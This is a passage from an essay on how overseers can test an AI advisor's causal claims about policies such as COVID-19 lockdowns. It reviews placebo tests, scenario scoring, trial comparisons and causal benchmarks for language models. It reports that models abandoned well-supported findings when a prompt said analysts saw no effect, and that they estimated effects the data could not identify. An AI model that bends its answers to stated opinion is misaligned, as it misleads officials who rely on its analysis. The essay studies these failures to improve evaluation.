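A placebo test applies a method to a case where the true effect is zero. For example, the analyst can pretend that a policy began earlier than it did and check whether the method finds an effect before the real date. The StopptCOVID evaluation's delay of minus one day was an accidental example. A method that finds effects too early is probably measuring something else, such as voluntary caution, though people may also respond when the government announces a policy, before it takes effect.

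The analyst can also assign one place's policy to another. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Sharma and colleagues to shuffle the interventions between countries and fit the models again. This test would have been useful because governments acted within weeks of each other. If pairing Italy's intervention dates with Portugal's deaths still produced a large effect for school closures, much of the original estimate might come from governments acting at similar times that spring.

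The usual placebo test in synthetic control studies of Sweden repeats the calculation for each comparison country, as if that country had been the exception. If many countries show gaps as large as Sweden's, the Swedish gap may be due to chance. *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* (Herby, 2026) reviews five such studies and reports that only two calculated a p-value this way. Cho's was 0.097 and Ege, Mellace and Menon's was about 0.17, so neither is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

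This is weaker evidence against lockdowns than it seems. Cho had 30 comparison countries, so the result would be 0.097 (3 ÷ 31) if two of them had gaps at least as large as Sweden's. Sweden would have needed the largest gap of all 31 countries to get below 0.05, so a real but moderate effect could easily fail the test.

Herby, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis that found almost no benefit from lockdowns, ran his own test using Sweden's winter holidays. Regions take them in different weeks, and skiers who travelled in week 9 brought back much more of the virus from the Alps. He divided Sweden into four imaginary countries by holiday week, all with the same policy, and estimated the effect of a lockdown on excess deaths in each. The estimated benefit was substantial in the week 9 regions but smaller in the other three groups, where it turned negative by the end of the summer. Herby concludes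 that the method mostly measures how much virus had arrived before the policy.

He is right that the national estimate depends heavily on early spread. But he expects a real lockdown effect to be similar in all four places, and it need not be. If a lockdown cuts later infections by a given percentage, it prevents more deaths where more people are already infected. So we would expect larger estimates in the week 9 regions if lockdowns worked, and also if the method were flawed. The negative estimates elsewhere are harder to reconcile with a large benefit.

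A related check is to look at an outcome the policy could not have changed. Deaths in the first week after a lockdown begins are a good choice, since nearly everyone who died that week caught the virus before the lockdown. Critics based their objection to one version of the California study on this check.

Deaths among young people are nearly another such outcome, because COVID-19 killed few of them. If a method found that a lockdown would have prevented many deaths at age 20, something would be wrong with the method. In the study by Ege and his co-authors, the estimated effect for Sweden came from people aged 65 and over, which is somewhat reassuring. But the virus kills mostly older people whether it spreads because there was no lockdown or because skiers brought it home early. The check can therefore detect differences unrelated to COVID-19, but it can't separate the effect of the policy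 from that of the early infections.

### Scoring projections whose assumptions came true

Tetlock suggested judging forecasters on their predictions for the course of action that was eventually taken. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected projections from several research teams, provides a large example. Between February 2021 and November 2022, it released 14 rounds of projections for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two levels of one uncertainty with two of another, such as high or low vaccination with a more or less contagious variant.

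A projection can miss because its scenario never happened or because the model was wrong. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by scoring only the weeks in which a scenario stayed close to reality. It first excludes weeks after an unexpected variant had become dominant, which happened on average 22 weeks into a round of projections. It then compares each scenario's assumptions with what was later known about vaccination and variants, and keeps the closest scenarios. About 31% of the combinations of scenario and week remained.

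In those weeks, the 95% intervals in the Hub's combined projection contained the recorded number 78% to 80% of the time, depending on the outcome, compared with 40% to 42% for a typical individual model. Combining models helped, but the combined projection was still overconfident. It correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of the increases, which hospitals most need to know about.

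Correct assumptions did not guarantee a good projection. The scenarios for the Delta variant covered its actual contagiousness, yet the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. If the selected scenarios were the most realistic and the models were sound, the projections from those scenarios should have been the most accurate. They were in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some projections were probably right for the wrong reasons.

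The most important part of a claim about policy is the difference between the scenarios with and without the intervention. Howerton and colleagues point out that someone deciding on an intervention needs this difference, but they did not evaluate it. Although three early rounds included scenarios with different levels of intervention, the team lacked the data to judge which level had come true.

### Two models with the same forecasts

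A small example shows how much that omission can matter. In the order model, each infected person infects three others (R = 3) unless a lockdown lowers R to two-thirds. In the fear model, R also starts at 3, but once a round of infection produces more than 2,000 cases, people become frightened and cut their contacts until R is 1. A lockdown lowers R further, to two-thirds, as in the order model.

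The government locks down after the fourth round.

| Round | New infections with the lockdown, both models | Without it, order model | Without it, fear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 8,100 | 2,700 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 24,300 | 2,700 |
| 7 | 800 | 72,900 | 2,700 |

The models make identical forecasts under the policy the government adopted. But over the last three rounds, the lockdown prevents 101,500 infections in the order model and 4,300 in the fear model.

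More data from this country would not help to choose between the two models, nor would a holdout test on other countries if they all locked down as soon as a round passed 2,000 cases. Neither model shows an effect before the lockdown, so both pass a placebo test with a false earlier date. Transmission noise can't reveal the effect of fear, because fear begins to matter at the same moment as the order.

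A country that passed 2,000 cases without locking down would help to test the two models, because the order model predicts 8,100 infections in its next round and the fear model predicts 2,700. An overseer can therefore ask an AI advisor to build a rival model that fits the record equally well but gives the policy as small an effect as possible, and then to look for a real case where the two models make different predictions. If the advisor finds one, such as Sweden or a US state without a stay-at-home order, the overseer still has to ask whether people there would have reacted in the same way. If it finds none, the choice between the models rests on assumptions, however good the forecasts are.

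| Check | What it can expose | What it misses | Record in lockdown research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout test on new countries | Models that predict badly under the policies adopted | Errors about the policy not adopted | Brauner's model passed, but its effects were too large for the third wave |
| Hiding or adding interventions | Estimates that absorb the effects of missing factors | Factors stronger than the interventions or tied to their timing | It favoured models with transmission noise; no later data settled whether their effects were right |
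| Varying data and assumptions | Results that depend on one arbitrary choice | Errors shared by every variation, and changes over time | The school effect was large in 96% of conditions, then fell from 38% to 7% |
| Applying effects to a later period | Effects that no longer hold | Whether they were right when first measured | First-wave effects overshot by 18 points, second-wave effects by 2 |
| Placebo date or place | Methods that find effects where none exist | Real effects too small to stand out among few countries | Sweden's gap was not significant in either study that reported a p-value; later data did not settle why |
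| Unaffected outcome | Differences that the policy cannot have caused | Other causes that act on the same outcomes as the policy | Early deaths cast doubt on one California estimate; the age pattern in Sweden fits both explanations |
| Scoring scenarios that came true | Overconfident or badly calibrated projections | The scenario that did not happen | The Hub's 95% intervals held about 79% of the time; its intervention scenarios went unassessed |

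## Can randomised trials stand in for the missing truth?

Randomised trials have already measured the effects of some policies. These trials assign the policy at random, so the untreated group shows, apart from chance differences between the groups, what would have happened to the treated group without the policy. An overseer can hide a trial's result, have an advisor estimate the same effect without the trial's control group, and see how far off the estimate is. Economists call this a within-study comparison.

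### A training programme and its missing control group

The economist Robert LaLonde published the most famous such comparison in 1986. The National Supported Work programme gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training, then tried to find them jobs. The women were on welfare, and the men were former addicts, former offenders or school dropouts. Because the programme had assigned people at random, LaLonde could calculate its effect on 1978 earnings directly. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) gives the effect as about $851 for women and $886 for men.

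LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an analyst without a trial would have had to do. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the two surveys had earned $14,000 and $19,000. He tried seven regression methods on six comparison groups. Many of the estimates were large and negative, which suggested that the training had done harm when it had actually helped. Their standard errors were modest, so an analyst would have had little warning that they were wrong, and tests of fit were not much help in choosing among the methods.

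In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba argued that better methods could reproduce the trial's result. They estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his characteristics would be in the programme, and discarded the survey men who did not resemble any participant. Their estimates came close to the trial's figure. But they used only men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 62% of LaLonde's treated men. For this group the trial's figure was $1,794 instead of $886.

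Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with ten methods, most of them modern. They also restricted each sample to men with close counterparts in the other group, which changes the trial's own estimate because it excludes some men.

| Survey used for comparison | Trial's answer | Estimates without the trial's control group |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, all men | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the trial |
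| First survey, comparable men only | $1,911 | Centred on the trial's answer |
| Second survey, all men | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| Second survey, comparable men only | $306 | All negative |

After the restriction, the methods mostly agreed with each other for both surveys. They showed roughly the right answer with the first survey and a loss with the second, though the samples were small enough that chance could explain the gap.

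A placebo test would have revealed a problem in both cases. Imbens and Xu estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training could have affected them. Every method gave a large negative estimate, even with the first survey. Imbens and Xu suspect that the famous match gave researchers false confidence. The match also held only on average. For men with particular characteristics, estimates from the full first survey ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 from the trial data.

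The trial's result had also been public for years when Dehejia and Wahba chose their methods, so their test wasn't blind. LaLonde's data are a poor test of what an AI advisor can do, because it has almost certainly read about them in training. The overseer needs trials whose results the advisor can't have seen.

### When the methods match

Researchers have since repeated LaLonde's exercise with other trials, including a second evaluation of American job training and an experiment with class sizes in Tennessee. Imbens and Xu conclude that methods without randomisation can sometimes reproduce a trial's results. These methods are most credible when analysts know and have measured what decided who got the policy, when treated cases have comparable untreated ones, and when placebo tests give estimates near zero. A survey of lottery players in Massachusetts passed placebo tests easily, probably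 because it recorded six years of earnings before the win.

National lockdowns meet the first two conditions poorly. Governments acted partly out of alarm, which is hard to measure, and few comparable countries went without a lockdown.

An overseer could use a method's past errors to correct its next estimate, but if those errors vary widely, the corrected estimate will still be uncertain. Suppose that in four earlier comparisons a method overstated the effect by 5 points, understated it by 3, overstated it by 8 and understated it by 6. Its average error is only 1 point too high, but the errors have a standard deviation of about 6.6. If the method now estimates a benefit of 10 points, the corrected figure is 9, give or take about 13, so the policy might do nothing.

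*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) develops this idea formally, using interventions known to have no effect to estimate how biases are distributed across studies. It notes that existing comparisons with trials offer no general way to learn the biases of a new set of studies. Even the correction in my example would be valid only if the new error came from the same distribution as the old ones, and it is doubtful that errors about epidemics are distributed like errors about job training.

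### Masks in Bangladesh and Denmark, gyms in Norway

Trials of measures against COVID-19 were rare. The largest, reported in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022), covered 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. In half the villages, the researchers gave households free masks, sent people to markets and mosques to remind others to wear them, and asked local leaders to set an example. Mask-wearing was 13.3% in the control villages and 42.3% in the campaign villages. Over about two months, the share of people who had both symptoms and antibodies was roughly 9% lower in the campaign villages (95% confidence interval 0 to 18%).

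Randomisation protects a comparison only if nothing afterwards changes who gets counted. *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* raises the serious objection that staff knew which villages had the campaign and enrolled significantly more people there. In the published figures, control villages reported 13,853 COVID-like illnesses (8.6% of participants) and campaign villages reported 13,307 (7.6%), which implies about 161,000 participants in the control villages and 175,000 in the campaign villages. The rate of illness was about 12% lower in the campaign villages, but the number of illnesses was only 4% lower. If staff enrolled extra healthy people in the campaign villages, some of the apparent benefit is an artefact.

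Researchers in Denmark randomised 6,024 adults individually, recommended masks to some of them, and compared infections after a month. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* reports that the odds of infection were 18% lower with the recommendation, with a 95% interval from 46% lower to 23% higher. Many participants did not wear their masks as advised. The trial also could not measure much of the benefit to other people. Widespread mask-wearing also makes infected people less contagious, according to *Face masks and COVID-19*.

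Without randomisation, masks can look far more effective. *Social Distancing, Mask Use, and Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* compared infected and uninfected adults in a Brazilian city and found an 87% lower risk among people who reported wearing masks when out. Part of the gap between 87% and 18% arises because the first figure estimates the effect of wearing a mask and the second estimates the effect of being advised to wear one. But people who wear masks are probably careful in other ways too, which creates the kind of bias LaLonde exposed.

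*Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway* (Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of relaxing the country's gym closure rule. In May 2020, the trial randomised 3,764 gym members in Oslo. Five gyms opened for half of them, with distancing and extra cleaning, while every other gym in the country stayed closed. Two weeks later, one of the 3,016 people who returned a test had tested positive. That person had been assigned to training but had not used the gym until the day of the test, and two people at their workplace had recently tested positive.

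There was hardly any virus to catch, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had designed the trial on the assumption that 1% of each group would test positive. Oslo recorded 105 new cases among 690,000 people in those two weeks, or 0.015%. The trial's interval extends to 0.156 percentage points of extra infections from training, about ten times the city's recorded rate. In a 2022 reply to critics, Helsingen and her co-authors agreed that incidence had been low and noted that nobody planning a trial can control this.

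The researchers' antibody tests a month after the trial began were positive for 0.8% of the training group and 2.4% of the untrained group. This is odd, because it is hard to see how going to a gym would prevent infection. The researchers had not tested for antibodies beforehand, so some of those who tested positive may have caught the virus before the trial. Fewer members of the untrained group had also returned the first test.

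### Why nobody has a trial of a lockdown

Infection crosses between the groups. Suppose each infected person infects two others, and staying at home halves a person's chance of catching the virus. A researcher picks half the residents of a town at random and keeps them at home. If everyone mixes freely and few are immune, the fifth round of infection looks like this:

| Who stays at home | New infections in round five, per initial infection |
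|---|---|
| Nobody | 32 |
| Half the town | 7.6 (5.1 among people going out, 2.5 among people at home) |
| Everyone | 1 |

The researcher compares 5.1 infections with 2.5 and concludes that staying at home halves infections, but a town-wide order would have cut them by 97%. The half of the town still going out does not show what would have happened without the policy, because it would have had 16 infections if nobody had stayed at home.

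Randomising whole villages, as in Bangladesh, captures much of this spillover, although people still travel between villages. For a national lockdown, the equivalent would be to randomise countries. A government could introduce a measure region by region in random order, but infections would cross regional borders too.

A small change may also be a poor guide to a large one. In *A conversation with Jason Abaluck*, Abaluck suggests that a bigger increase in mask-wearing might prevent more infections. If the effect were proportional, going from no masks to universal masks would cut infections by about 31%. But the effect could be larger, because each infection avoided can prevent others, or smaller, because people who wear masks only under pressure may wear them badly. Likewise, we can learn little about opening every gym in a winter wave from a trial in five half-used gyms in a city with few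 cases.

People also respond to a policy as a whole. Abaluck and colleagues found that physical distancing rose from 24.1% to 29.2% in the villages with the mask campaign, perhaps because the campaign made people take the virus more seriously. The 9% is therefore the effect of the whole campaign. A national lockdown comes with a televised address, closed workplaces and the knowledge that everyone else is under the same order, and a researcher can't assign any of these to a random half of the population.

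### Predicting experiments before anyone sees the results

Trials can also test an AI advisor that answers from what it has learned. The overseer gives it the plan of an experiment and asks for the result.

The early evidence came from a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. In the version that *Nature* published, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), the correlation remained high for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff. It was lower for 15 very large experiments that each tested many treatments, but still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

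Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be badly wrong about their size. A model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation, and GPT-4's predictions were about twice the real size, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Such predictions are good enough for choosing the better of two leaflets, but a minister weighing lives against costs needs to know the size of the effect.

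Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) has the most current figures on AI forecasts of effect size. She gave six models the registered plans of economic studies, with no web access, and asked for numerical forecasts. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026, and she scored each model only on papers released after its cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers.

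Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 1.6 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that happens to 10% of people. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80% intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results, a much better match than the US Scenario Modeling Hub achieved with its 95% intervals.

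The forecasts are impressive, but most of the effects were small, so a forecast of zero would often have been close. Astra's squared error was about 47% lower than that of always predicting zero. Some of the remaining error is chance variation in the trials, and after Vivalt adjusted for it, the reduction was about 62%. Much of the rest comes from large misses on a few papers, the kind of error an overseer would worry about most.

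The sample also favours the models somewhat. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions, but most had no matching number in the finished papers. The plans were detailed, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. A policy that a minister is still considering rarely has such a detailed plan.

### Realistic people, wrong effects

Some AI advisors estimate a policy's effect by simulating how people would behave under it. GABLE, which produced the claim about France's second lockdown, works this way. Developers often check such simulations by comparing the simulated people with real ones.

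In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether that check is enough. They had three small, older models simulate each participant in a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. On a scale of 0 to 100, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as predictions from simple regressions trained on human answers. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions. These errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action in the human data (0.11), but more strongly in one model's simulated data (0.39).

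Choosing a setup for its realism could make its estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that best reproduced the answers of untreated people, errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

Mao and colleagues used one of the three models, GPT-4o mini, for GABLE's French estimate. The error may not be the same size for distancing in an epidemic, which is a different behaviour from acting on climate change. But it is another reason not to treat GABLE's good record under the actual rules as strong evidence about the lockdown's effect. Mao and colleagues could test GABLE's estimates of effects more directly by having it predict the change in distancing in a trial like the one in Bangladesh.

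### From experiments to a whole country

Newer models would probably do better than those Li and Ji tested. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models on past experiments improved their predictions for unseen studies. Yet even a perfect forecaster of trials could mislead a government. In the town where half the residents stay at home, it would correctly predict a 50% reduction in the trial, but a minister who applied that number to a town-wide order would be badly wrong. The advisor also needs a model of how infection spreads, which the trial does not test.

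A national policy also operates in circumstances that no trial included, so the advisor must know how effects change with circumstances. GPT-4 was weak at this. *The AI interviewer* reports that it reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. An overseer should ask for a current model's record on interactions separately from its overall score.

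Forecasts of trials are most useful for the parts of a claim that a trial can measure, such as how much a campaign raises mask-wearing. Policymakers and public health experts, including some at the World Health Organization and the World Bank, could not easily tell which strategies would work best when Abaluck and colleagues asked them before the Bangladesh trial. An AI advisor that could tell would already help a minister design a campaign. The overseer can check whether an advisor has this ability by having it commit to forecasts for trials still under way, starting with those that randomise whole communities.

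There are few results against which to score forecasts about whole-country policies. Vivalt drew her questions from 39 papers, 37 of which used randomisation. The other two evaluated bans on phones in schools and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, which are much closer to what governments decide. Both used difference-in-differences, so matching their results is good evidence for a forecast only if the assumption of parallel trends holds. A larger test of national policies would have to rely on published observational estimates for most of its answers.

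## How well do AI systems do on causal questions with known answers?

Published estimates can supply answers for testing AI systems on national policies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, used to compare systems. Some causal benchmarks take their keys from published findings, and some from the research designs behind those findings. Others use invented data, in which the researchers chose the effect. The source of the key affects what a good score means, because a published finding may be wrong, or the AI system may have read it in training. The effect in invented data is certain, but it holds in a world much simpler than any country.

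### Forty policies that somebody tried

The benchmark in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* covers 40 policies that researchers have evaluated, from smaller school classes in Tennessee to fines for Israeli parents who picked up their children late from daycare. Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts. Of the 8,000 answers, 79.6% matched the answer key. GPT-5.2 scored 96.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine scored between 63% and 65% without seeing the answers. The models were tested in May 2026 and are no longer the newest. GPT-6 Astra, which some later benchmarks include, would probably do better than most of them.

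The overall score overstates the models' ability because the correct answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions is no, so a model that always answered no would get full marks on them. The models scored 98.7% on these questions and 69.3% on the other 26, which are about the direction of change and have three possible answers.

The prompt mattered about as much as the model:

| What the prompt adds to the question | All 40 questions | The 26 questions about direction |
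|---|---|---|
| A request to list causal channels and confounders first | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| A request to think step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Nothing | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| A statement that the model is an experienced econometrician | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| A claim that the policy had no effect, attributed to analysts | 57.1% | 34.2% |

The last prompt was meant to imitate a false expert consensus, but its wording is milder. The model is told only that "some analysts argue" that the policy had no meaningful effect, and is then asked whether it agrees. Accuracy on the questions about direction still fell from 72.0% to 34.2%, about what guessing among three options would give. The overall accuracy of 57.1% understates this fall because "no effect" happens to point to the right answer on the yes-or-no questions.

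An AI system can reasonably give some weight to what analysts think, but it should not abandon a well-supported finding because of one unsourced sentence. Government officials may well include their department's view when they put a question to an AI advisor. An overseer can test whether such views sway the answer by asking the question once with no opinion attached, once with a statement that analysts think the policy did nothing, and once with a statement that analysts think it had a large effect. If the answer changes to match the stated opinion, it is poor evidence about the policy.

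Taking the majority answer over ten runs raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because a model that was wrong tended to give the same wrong answer each time. An answer that is the same in all ten runs may therefore still be wrong.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* attributes many of the errors to intuition. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points where the finding was what most people would expect, but by only 13.8 points where it was surprising. However, on questions about direction, the models did no better overall when the finding was obvious (68.2%) than when it was surprising (69%). If intuition were the main problem, they would probably have done better on the obvious ones.

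Some errors may come from misreading the question. Suppose smaller classes raised test scores, and a model is asked what would have happened without them. The right answer is "decrease", but a model with correct information about the policy's effect may report that effect instead and answer "increase". On a surprising question, the same mistake can cancel out an error about the effect. The daycare fines made parents later, so without them lateness would have decreased. A model that misjudges the fines as having reduced lateness, and also misreads the question, will answer "decrease" and be marked correct. An overseer can catch this by asking both what the policy did and what would have happened without it.

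The answer key also has weaknesses. The models did worst on US laws that let people carry concealed handguns, where only 38% of answers matched the finding that these laws increase violent crime. The paper acknowledges that researchers still dispute this finding, so an answer that differs from the key on such a question may be wrong, or it may match what other researchers have concluded.

### Has the model already read the answer?

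Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's answers or the papers that contain them. This is very likely here because the benchmark includes only studies prominent enough to have been in that data. An advisor's ability to recall evidence about past policies is useful, but no findings exist for a policy that nobody has tried.

The paper argues that the models were not simply looking up results, because accuracy had no clear relationship with a study's citation count. This is weak evidence, because even the least cited of the 40 prominent studies was probably in the training data, and 40 cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

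Comparing old and new papers is more informative. For *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 744 published studies of policies. They gave models the background and the policy, but no data, and asked for a study design. Most of the marks were for the method, main variable and groups compared, and the rest were for control variables, outcome, reasoning, and an explanation that included the direction of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.746 on the 670 older papers but 0.578 on the 74 papers published in 2025.

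| Part of the design | Older papers | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.529 | 0.493 |
| Control variables | 0.942 | 0.652 |
| Outcome variable | 0.924 | 0.658 |
| Explanation, including direction of effect | 0.780 | 0.517 |

Shi and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some of the older papers. That would explain why the score for choosing a method hardly changed, while the scores for identifying a paper's particular variables, which are easy to get right for anyone who has read it, fell sharply. But memory may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of papers also differ in other ways. For example, difference-in-differences accounts for 57% of the 2025 papers and 36% of the older ones.

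As with trials, the score to ask for is the advisor's score on studies published after its training ended. Even that score may be slightly too high, because many papers circulate as drafts for years before publication.

### Good estimates from faulty designs

Other benchmarks give the model data to analyze. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions with their datasets, taken from 73 research papers, mainly in political science, and three textbooks. It scored identification and estimation separately. For identification, the model had to name the type of design, the exact effect, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and whatever else the design requires. For estimation, it had to calculate the effect and its standard error.

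GPT-5.3 chose the right type of design for 81.0% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 37.9%. Even so, its median error was only 13.5%, and 83.3% of its estimates fell inside the 95% interval of the reference analysis. It found a significant effect in the opposite direction in only two of the 174 cases.

Some of the faults in the designs are minor. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election. In 28 of the 44 questions with this design, the model recognised the design but gave the effect the wrong technical label, which does not necessarily change the estimate.

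Another 24 failures came from a single textbook dataset on home visits to infants, which the model treated as a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. The data originally came from a real randomised trial, and a statistician later removed some participants to create an exercise in analysing non-random data. Contamination is therefore another possible cause, as the model may have recognised the original trial.

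Other faults would matter a great deal in policy work. In 42 cases, the model left out control variables that the reference design needs. When asked how quotas for women in parliament affect public health spending, it used no controls, while the reference analysis adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country.

The model also failed to use methods that the data allowed, such as instrumental variables. An instrumental variable changes who gets a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. One study of how sisters influence men's views on gender roles used the sex of the next-younger sibling as its instrument, because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 instead compared men with different shares of sisters among their siblings. Its median error was 50.1% on questions that need an instrumental variable.

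GPT-5.3's good estimates are less reassuring for untried policies than they look. When a published answer exists, an overseer can see that an estimate is close to it and perhaps excuse a faulty design. For an untried policy, the overseer has to judge the estimate by its design, which was the weaker part of GPT-5.3's work. But the benchmark may be too strict about design, because it accepts only one per question and other researchers might defend a different one.

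Real studies are also harder than teaching examples. In *CauSciBench*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 for choosing a method on real studies, compared with 82 on both textbook examples and synthetic data. Models often fell back on ordinary regression, which adjusts for measured differences and assumes that nothing unmeasured matters, so in lockdown research it would ignore the effect of fear. OpenAI's models also chose the right control variables only about half the time on real studies. The models tested are fairly old, but the gap is a reason to ask whether an AI advisor's score came from real studies or tidier examples.

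Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-5-mini's score on real studies from 61 to 54, although similar prompts had greatly improved answers on 40 past policies. An overseer can't safely assume that a prompt that works for one kind of causal question will work for another.

### Knowing when the data cannot answer

Researchers can test a model on newly invented data, so that the answers cannot have appeared in its training data. They can also write questions that the invented data cannot answer and check whether the model declines to answer them.

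*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) begins with a diagram of what causes what. A language model turns the diagram into a story, and a program generates data that follow it. An AI agent receives the story and the data and can write code to analyse them. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so comparing farms that irrigate with farms that do not would be misleading.

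The subsidy is an instrumental variable. With a further assumption, it can be used to estimate the effect on farms that irrigate because of the subsidy, but not the average effect on all farms. An agent asked for that average should decline to estimate it. The most common reasoning error among the 12 agents was to claim that an effect could be identified from the data when it could not, usually because the story contained an instrument like this one.

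Leban and colleagues ran two exams three times each, one with 100 tasks modelled on real datasets and the other with 200 harder ones. The table shows both kinds of error for five of the agents, as a share of the cases in which the question could not be answered from the data or the agent declined to answer.

| Agent | Answered when it should have declined: realistic exam | Same, hard exam | Declined when it could have answered: realistic exam | Same, hard exam |
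|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0% | 8.8% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.2% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.8% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 16.8% |

Astra did very well. The realistic exam has only 16 unanswerable questions per run, so its percentages are rough, but the difference between Astra and most of the others is too large to be explained by the small number of questions. Claude Fable 5.1's 47.9% may be somewhat unfair because its safety filters blocked some of the stories and missing answers count as failures. The researchers removed stories that triggered the filters from the hard exam.

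All the agents were overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in about three-quarters of the misses the estimate was roughly right but the interval was too narrow. Astra came only fourth on the hard exam because of its intervals. Vivalt had found that models' intervals were fairly accurate when forecasting trial results, so an overseer can't assume that a model well calibrated on one task will be well calibrated on another.

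Poor measurement made the agents' estimates much less accurate. In the hard exam, the agents often saw several noisy indicators of a quantity instead of the quantity itself, much as epidemiologists see case counts instead of infections. The median error was 5 to 15 times as large in the most severe version of this problem as in the mildest, while the agents' decisions about whether to answer changed much less.

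The agents had a large advantage over anyone studying a lockdown because the story they were given described the causes, including soil permeability, which it said nobody had measured. Every agent reconstructed the diagram almost perfectly. Astra's low error rate therefore shows that it can work out what follows from a causal structure someone has described. Nobody supplies such a description for a real epidemic. If the person asking about a lockdown leaves out voluntary caution, an agent that reasons perfectly from what it was told may conclude that the data identify the lockdown's effect.

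*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, tests models on 75 datasets built with common statistical traps. The easiest version of a question may name the variable to adjust for, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. The best model, o4-mini, scored 57% on the easiest versions, 33% on the hardest and 43% on average when it could write code. Newer models would surely score higher, but a minister's question usually resembles the hardest version.

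Du and colleagues also tested whether a drink's name could override the data. They generated data in which the drink improved health and data in which it harmed health, and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" in each, making four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, no better than chance.

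These models are about two years old, but an overseer can easily repeat the test with a current one. The advisor analyses the data once with the policy labelled "lockdown" and once with it labelled "measure A". The name can legitimately affect the estimate if the advisor uses outside knowledge about lockdowns, but then the advisor should state what that knowledge is and how much it changed the estimate.

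### An answer key that is itself a counterfactual

A recent benchmark is closer to what an AI advisor would do, because its questions are about the effects of whole-platform policies. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the Chinese social media platform Weibo, where users can attach corrections to other people's posts. They picked five rule changes from 2023 to 2025, such as paying users for approved corrections.

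Each model read the new policy and figures from before it took effect, then predicted whether four measures of activity, such as the number of corrections submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same. Each measure had one question about the first two weeks and one about days 29 to 90, and there were 40 questions in total. GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% right, the other three models got between 39% and 53%, and 12 human forecasters averaged 50.0%.

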